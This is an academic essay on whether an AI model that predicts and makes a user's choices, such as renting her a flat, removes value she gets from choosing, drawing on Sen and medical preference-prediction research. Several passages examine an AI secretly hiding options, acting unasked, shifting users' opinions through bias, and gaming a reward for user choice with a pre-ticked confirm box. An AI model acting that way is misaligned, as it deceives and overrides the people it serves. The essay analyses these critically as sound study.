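In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen imagines a dictator who decides where everyone works, what they produce and what they buy. Each person gets the same job, income and goods she would have had if everyone had chosen freely. Sen thinks she may still have good reason to prefer choosing freely.

The tenant may dislike taking orders from a dictator. We can remove that reason by replacing the dictator with her AI assistant. The assistant reads the listings, correctly predicts that she would pick the Mill Street flat, and rents it for her on terms she would have accepted. It threatens nobody, and nobody else profits from its choice. If she still has reason to mind, the reason can't be that the flat is worse or that another person imposed their will on her.

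### What a perfect prediction would have to match

No such assistant exists. The closest real proposal comes from medicine, where relatives often have to guess which treatment an unconscious patient would want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a plan to train a language model on a patient's emails, health records and other writing to predict this. They report that an early prototype by other researchers was right up to 70.6 per cent of the time. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that relatives misjudge the patient's wishes in around a third of cases, so they do about as well as the prototype. Another model, which used interviews, predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85 per cent accuracy, which is close to how well people reproduce their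 own answers two weeks later.

If people don't always give the same answer to the same question, it may be unclear what a perfect predictor should predict. Suppose the tenant would pick Mill Street today but Park Road in two weeks. The assistant can match only one of these choices. If someone randomizes on purpose, as many of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants seemed to, the assistant could at best predict the odds of each choice.

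She may also not yet know what she prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values. A tenant who has never had to weigh a balcony against a shorter commute may have no ranking for the assistant to discover. The assistant would have to predict how she would weigh them, including what she would notice when she viewed the flats. Let us assume it can do this, and that she would have chosen Mill Street.

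### The argument for a difference

The argument that she gets a different outcome has three steps:

1. Two outcomes are different if a person can reasonably prefer one to the other.
2. A person can reasonably prefer having chosen something herself to having it chosen for her, even if she gets the same thing.
3. So the Mill Street flat picked by the AI is a different outcome from the Mill Street flat picked by the tenant.

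The conclusion is about comprehensive outcomes, since we have assumed that the culmination outcome is the same.

The first premise is Broome's test. Someone who dislikes splitting outcomes can reject it, treat the flat as one outcome whoever picks it, and let the tenant's preferences depend on who chooses, as Sen does. The tenant would have the same reason to want to pick, so the premise makes little practical difference. The premise also allows for a tenant who doesn't mind who picks, since she can face two outcomes and value them equally.

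The second premise is more controversial. The usual reason for choosing for ourselves is that we know our own tastes best, and a perfect predictor removes that reason. A sceptic could argue that people value choosing only because others have so often chosen badly for them. On this view, a tenant who insists on picking for herself when the predictor is reliable is taking an unnecessary precaution.

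The sceptic is right about people who choose only for the results. But some of Scanlon's reasons for valuing choice still apply even with a perfect predictor, such as wanting a present to show that the giver has thought about it.

Medical ethicists disagree about how far a prediction can replace a patient's own decision. Funer and Hempeler compare predictions with advance directives, which record the treatment people want if they later can't decide. They put the directive first because it is better evidence of what the patient wants and because writing it is an act of self-determination. They quote Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A perfect predictor would remove only the first reason. Some acts take effect only if a particular person performs or authorizes them. Even if the assistant reliably predicts that the tenant will sign a lease,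 she owes no rent until she signs it or authorizes someone to sign for her.

Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, argues that respecting patients' autonomy involves more than giving them the right treatment. He would justify predictors by other benefits, such as honouring a patient's identity and sparing relatives distress. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), who want to build the predictor, reply in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* that respect for autonomy comes in degrees. They think that when a patient can't decide, following her own values respects her more than relying on what others consider best for her. But whenever she can decide, they give her own choice priority over the predictor's.

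This debate doesn't fully establish the second premise, because it is about what doctors owe their patients. The tenant could have a right to decide and be no better off for using it. Some of the case for such a right also depends on the risk that real predictors will make mistakes or be misused, and we have assumed that neither happens. But the premise requires only that a person can reasonably prefer to choose. That is plausible for a home, a present or a medical treatment. It is much less plausible for two equally good lotteries, although some people pay to choose between those too.

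The argument also applies when a person prefers that someone else choose. Sen's garden-party guest reasonably prefers the best chair when someone else gives it to her, so the outcome depends on the chooser for her too. The argument therefore shows that the AI's pick can be a different outcome, but not whether that outcome is worse, or by how much.

### Small differences, delegation and later approval

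A critic could accept the argument but say the difference is usually negligible. The median participant in Freundt and colleagues' main experiment would pay only 0.9 per cent to choose. That is less than 2 cents on a 2-euro carton of milk, and most people would pay more than that to avoid being asked which carton they want.

The reply is convincing for milk, but small losses can add up if people stop practising. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides autonomy within a particular area of life or work into competence, the ability to make informed judgements in that area, and authenticity, which means that the values behind those judgements are one's own. It cites financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers, and about how to do their own tasks, as they relied more on AI. In another study, students gave each other better feedback with an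 AI tool but did significantly worse once they lost it.

Buijsman and colleagues accept some such losses. If a programmer gets worse at writing code alone but produces better code with an AI, that may be a good exchange. They worry more when people lose control over their decisions and values. A perfect predictor wouldn't remove this worry, because it picks what the tenant would pick. If she forgets how to judge a flat, it will choose as badly as she would.

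Another reply is that delegating is itself a way of choosing, as Sunstein argues. If the tenant tells the assistant to find and rent a flat, she has exercised her authority and shares responsibility for the result. Delegation preserves her decision right, but it doesn't make her the author of the selection, because she chose a delegate and not a flat. Similarly, someone who commissions a portrait chooses the painter and may love the picture, but she hasn't painted it.

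It also matters how well the tenant can judge the delegate. Buijsman and colleagues point out that people can usually see when a shovel is broken, but AI systems seldom show signs that they are about to fail, so people often rely on them too much or too little. A perfect assistant never fails, but the tenant may have no more evidence of this than someone whose mediocre assistant has been lucky so far, and so may be unable to tell that she is right to trust it.

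Finally, the tenant might move in, like the flat and say it is exactly what she would have picked. Her approval may mean she has nothing to complain about, but it can't change who made the choice.

Approval also proves little if the assistant has influenced her taste. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others in which people wrote about social media with help from a language model biased for or against it. Their posts tended to follow the model's bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

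An assistant could therefore make its predictions come true either by learning that the tenant likes quiet streets or by showing her so many that she comes to like them. Either way, its pick would match her taste and she would approve of it. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if that person can become aware of it. If the tenant found out what the assistant had been showing her and still liked the flat, her approval would mean more.

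Approval also carries more weight if she gives it beforehand. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that a predictor could fill in an advance directive for someone to correct and approve while she still can. The AI would draft the directive, but it would take effect because she approved it.

### Six ways for an AI to act

How much of the choice the tenant keeps depends on what the assistant does. In the first five cases below, she ends up in the same Mill Street flat. The last case involves a much simpler machine.

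| What the machine does | What she keeps | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly hides the other listings, so that she picks Mill Street | The flat, and the feeling of having chosen it | Her other options, and the truth about them |
| Rents the flat unasked, then tells her | The flat, and the chance to object afterwards | The decision, including whether to delegate |
| Rents the flat on her instructions | The decision to delegate, and the criteria | The final pick |
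| Offers a shortlist of Mill Street and Park Road | The final pick | Control over what to leave out |
| Picks Mill Street and rents it unless she objects within a day | The power to refuse | The first move, and perhaps her attention |
| Keeps the flat at the temperature she has set | The choice of temperature | Control over when the heating comes on |

Hiding the listings would let the tenant enjoy having found her own flat and let the assistant be sure of the result. If procedural utility were only a feeling, this would be an excellent solution, so explaining what is wrong with it means looking at what actually happened. Earp and colleagues discuss a similar case of Annoni's, in which a doctor secretly gives a competent patient a placebo because he reasonably assumes that she would want it. Neither side defends the doctor. Annoni uses the case to argue that a treatment can match a patient's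 values without respecting her autonomy. Earp and colleagues reply that deceiving a competent patient undermines her choices, however well the treatment fits her values.

An assistant that acts unasked but openly at least allows the tenant to complain, and perhaps to cancel the lease. Sunstein's defence of delegation doesn't apply, because she hasn't delegated anything. Acting unasked is easier to justify in an emergency. If someone else will take the flat within the hour and the tenant doesn't answer her phone, she is a little like the unconscious patient, and following a good prediction may be the most respectful thing the assistant can do.

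Instructions can leave the assistant almost everything or almost nothing to decide. If a user says "Find me somewhere to live", the assistant can choose from the whole market. If she says "Find me a quiet flat with two rooms for under 950 euros", it might have three flats to choose from. If she says "Rent the flat on Mill Street", she has picked the flat herself and the assistant only handles the paperwork.

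The choice between a shortlist and a veto also comes up in medicine. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed for a predictor. Doctors and relatives could use its prediction as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that holds unless a relative objects, or as a strong default that holds unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

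There is evidence that people use a veto poorly. According to Buijsman and colleagues, people whose main task is to correct an AI tend to stop paying attention. In one study they cite, consultants solved problems 23 per cent less well when a language model wrote the first draft of their report than when they wrote it themselves. People can also be penalised for using a veto. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than a system called NarxCare advises may be labelled overprescribers, and can even lose their licence.

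Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people a separate task instead of having them check the machine's work. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examined the same images independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. Screening became more efficient and detected more cancers, and the radiologist kept practising. Similarly, the assistant could check the leases while the tenant viewed the flats.

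Few people would feel that an ordinary thermostat had taken a choice away from them, because they pick the temperature and the device only works out when to turn on the heating. A learning thermostat that predicts a tenant would like 18 degrees tonight, and sets itself to that, has picked the temperature for her. Yet even an ordinary thermostat takes something away from a person who enjoys tending a fire. How much a person loses when an AI decides for her therefore depends on which decisions she cares about making, as well as on how many the AI makes.

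### Learning from the guest who takes the hard chair

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows the tenant's tastes. Many AI systems learn people's tastes from their choices, much as economists do with revealed preference. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on making AI systems follow human values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent of the papers, 87 per cent used some form of utility maximization, and 79 per cent had no explanation of what "values" meant. The sample came from papers that cited four influential works, most of them on training AI with human feedback. This probably inflated the first two figures, because that kind of training relies on preferences and maximization.

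According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the most common model in this research assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they like best. The probability that someone chooses option x is proportional to

exp(β × u(x))

where u(x) is the utility of x to her and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she makes fewer and fewer mistakes.

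Suppose a robot with this model watches Sen's garden-party guest, who values the soft chair at 10 and the hard one at 6 but won't take the best chair herself. The robot knows nothing about manners. It considers two possibilities equally likely at first, that she values the soft chair at 10 and the hard one at 6, or the other way round. With β = 0.5, the probability that she takes the hard chair is

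- 1 ÷ (1 + e²) = 12 per cent if she likes soft chairs
- 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²) = 88 per cent if she likes hard chairs

After seeing her take the hard chair once, the robot is 88 per cent confident that she likes hard chairs. Its confidence in this mistaken belief grows each time she does the same, reaching 99.8 per cent after two more parties. Asked to seat her at the next party, it gives her the hard chair, although she would have been delighted if it had offered her the soft one.

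The model can't represent the fruit lover's menu dependence either, because it implies that the odds of choosing an apple over a particular mango stay the same whatever else is in the basket.

A robot can make a similar mistake if it is wrong about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. The robot assumes that she also saw a cheaper, larger packet, and concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If we think of the guest's manners as a rule that forbids her the soft chair, the robot makes the same error about her, because it assumes she was free to take it.

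Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds, where a robot learned from routes that a simulated person demonstrated. The typical error did no harm, because the robot still found an equally good route. But a few errors were very harmful, and in the worst case a robot could learn the opposite of what the person wanted. The error in the guest's case is the harmful kind, because the robot gets her ranking of the chairs backwards.

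A robot that knew about her rule would conclude nothing from her taking a hard chair when the rule allowed no other kind. That is safer, but the robot still wouldn't know that she likes soft chairs. It would have to ask her, or see how she reacts when the host gives her one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest two improvements to the standard model. One is to treat people's apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and attention. This could explain the shopper, who didn't look at every packet, but not the guest, who has noticed both chairs and makes no mistake. The other is to assume that people judge each option by several values separately, then weigh these judgements to decide. The robot could then learn that the guest rates the soft chair highly for comfort and poorly for politeness. When the host chooses her chair, politeness no longer counts against the soft one, and the robot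 can correctly predict that she would like it. But it would first have to learn that politeness was one of her values, which it couldn't do from her choice of the hard chair alone.

### Deciding whether to act for someone

An assistant can know exactly which flats the tenant likes and still ignore who chooses. Suppose every flat costs 900 euros a month and living in the Mill Street flat is worth 1,000 euros a month to her. If the assistant rents it for her, she gets the same flat without the search, which she would pay the equivalent of 10 euros a month to avoid. If the assistant's objective covers only end results and effort, it counts 1,010 euros for renting the flat on her behalf and 1,000 for letting her do it, so it rents the flat.

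Suppose choosing her home is worth 5 per cent of the flat's value to her, or 50 euros a month. A flat she picks herself is then worth 1,000 + 50 = 1,050 euros, more than 1,010, so the assistant should leave the choice to her.

A better pick can outweigh this. If the assistant finds a flat worth 1,080 euros that she would have missed, letting it act is worth 1,080 + 10 = 1,090 euros, which is more than 1,050. With these figures, it should act whenever it can find a flat worth more than 1,040 euros to her.

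But the assistant could show her the better flat and let her pick it. Even if she still had to do the whole search, that would be worth 1,080 plus 5 per cent, or 1,134 euros, more than either alternative. The assistant should therefore rent the flat without asking only if there is no time to ask, or if asking would cost her more than the 44 euros a month she would gain.

An engineer could give the assistant an objective that takes into account who chose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that a utility function can cover a whole sequence of events, including who picked the flat. The simpler reward functions common in AI research add up a score for each moment, so they can reflect who chose only if the system's description of each moment includes the relevant history. The difficulty is estimating how much choosing is worth.

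The 5 per cent comes from Freundt and colleagues' experiment, where participants paid nothing for their lotteries. The tenant pays 900 euros for a flat worth 1,000, so she gains 100 euros, and 5 per cent of that is 5 euros. If this is the right comparison, picking Mill Street herself is worth 1,005 euros, and the assistant should rent it for her after all. We can't tell from the experiment whether to take 5 per cent of the gain or of the full value, because participants didn't have to buy anything.

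The average also combines people who would pay 14 per cent to choose with people who would pay 9 per cent not to. If we apply these figures to the value of the flat, a tenant of the first kind values picking Mill Street herself at 1,140 euros and would rather do that than have the assistant rent her the flat worth 1,080. A tenant of the second kind values picking it at 910 euros and would want the assistant to act even if it saved her no effort. An assistant that used 5 per cent for everybody would sometimes choose for the first tenant against her wishes and leave the second with decisions she didn't want.

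So the assistant would have to estimate each person's figure from her behaviour, which may not show whether she likes choosing or just distrusts the assistant's taste in flats. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the more a utility function can express, the harder it is to infer from what people do. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may prefer apples, but without some limit on the possible utility functions, she may equally have wanted to buy exactly ten apples followed by two oranges. This is close to Sen's complaint about relabelling.

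The assistant may also change what it is trying to measure. Buijsman and colleagues cite evidence that doctors become less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI. A tenant who lost confidence this way would hand over more decisions. If the assistant took this as a sign that she cared less about choosing, it would take over more of them, and she would get less practice.

An assistant rewarded whenever the user chooses could earn the reward by showing her Mill Street with the box already ticked and asking her to press "confirm". She would technically have chosen, but she might get little of what makes choosing worth 50 euros to her.

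Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have AI systems follow standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. They think learning a reward from behaviour suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Setting a thermostat might be one such task. For renting a flat, a rule such as "never sign a lease without asking" doesn't require an estimate of what choosing is worth. It also suits people who wouldn't sell the choice of their home at any price. But it would annoy people who would pay not to choose, so it needs an exception for users who tell the assistant to go ahead without asking.

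Smart and colleagues argue more broadly that treating values as preferences to maximize assumes a narrow theory of what people care about, which researchers adopt without defending. A defender of preferences could answer that the wish to be asked is also a preference, and that modellers are wrong to leave it out. That answer works for tenants who can put a price on being asked, but less well for someone who regards the decision as hers to make whatever the price.

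A perfect predictor would also predict this wish. If it predicted that the tenant would rather find her own home, it would satisfy her preferences by withholding its prediction about the flat and letting her look. Funer and Hempeler note that patients, too, may have preferences about how others work out what they want. But if the assistant predicted that the tenant wouldn't want to be asked, and rented the flat on that basis, it would be treating its prediction that she would give permission as actual permission. She can avoid this by telling it in advance which decisions to bring to her.
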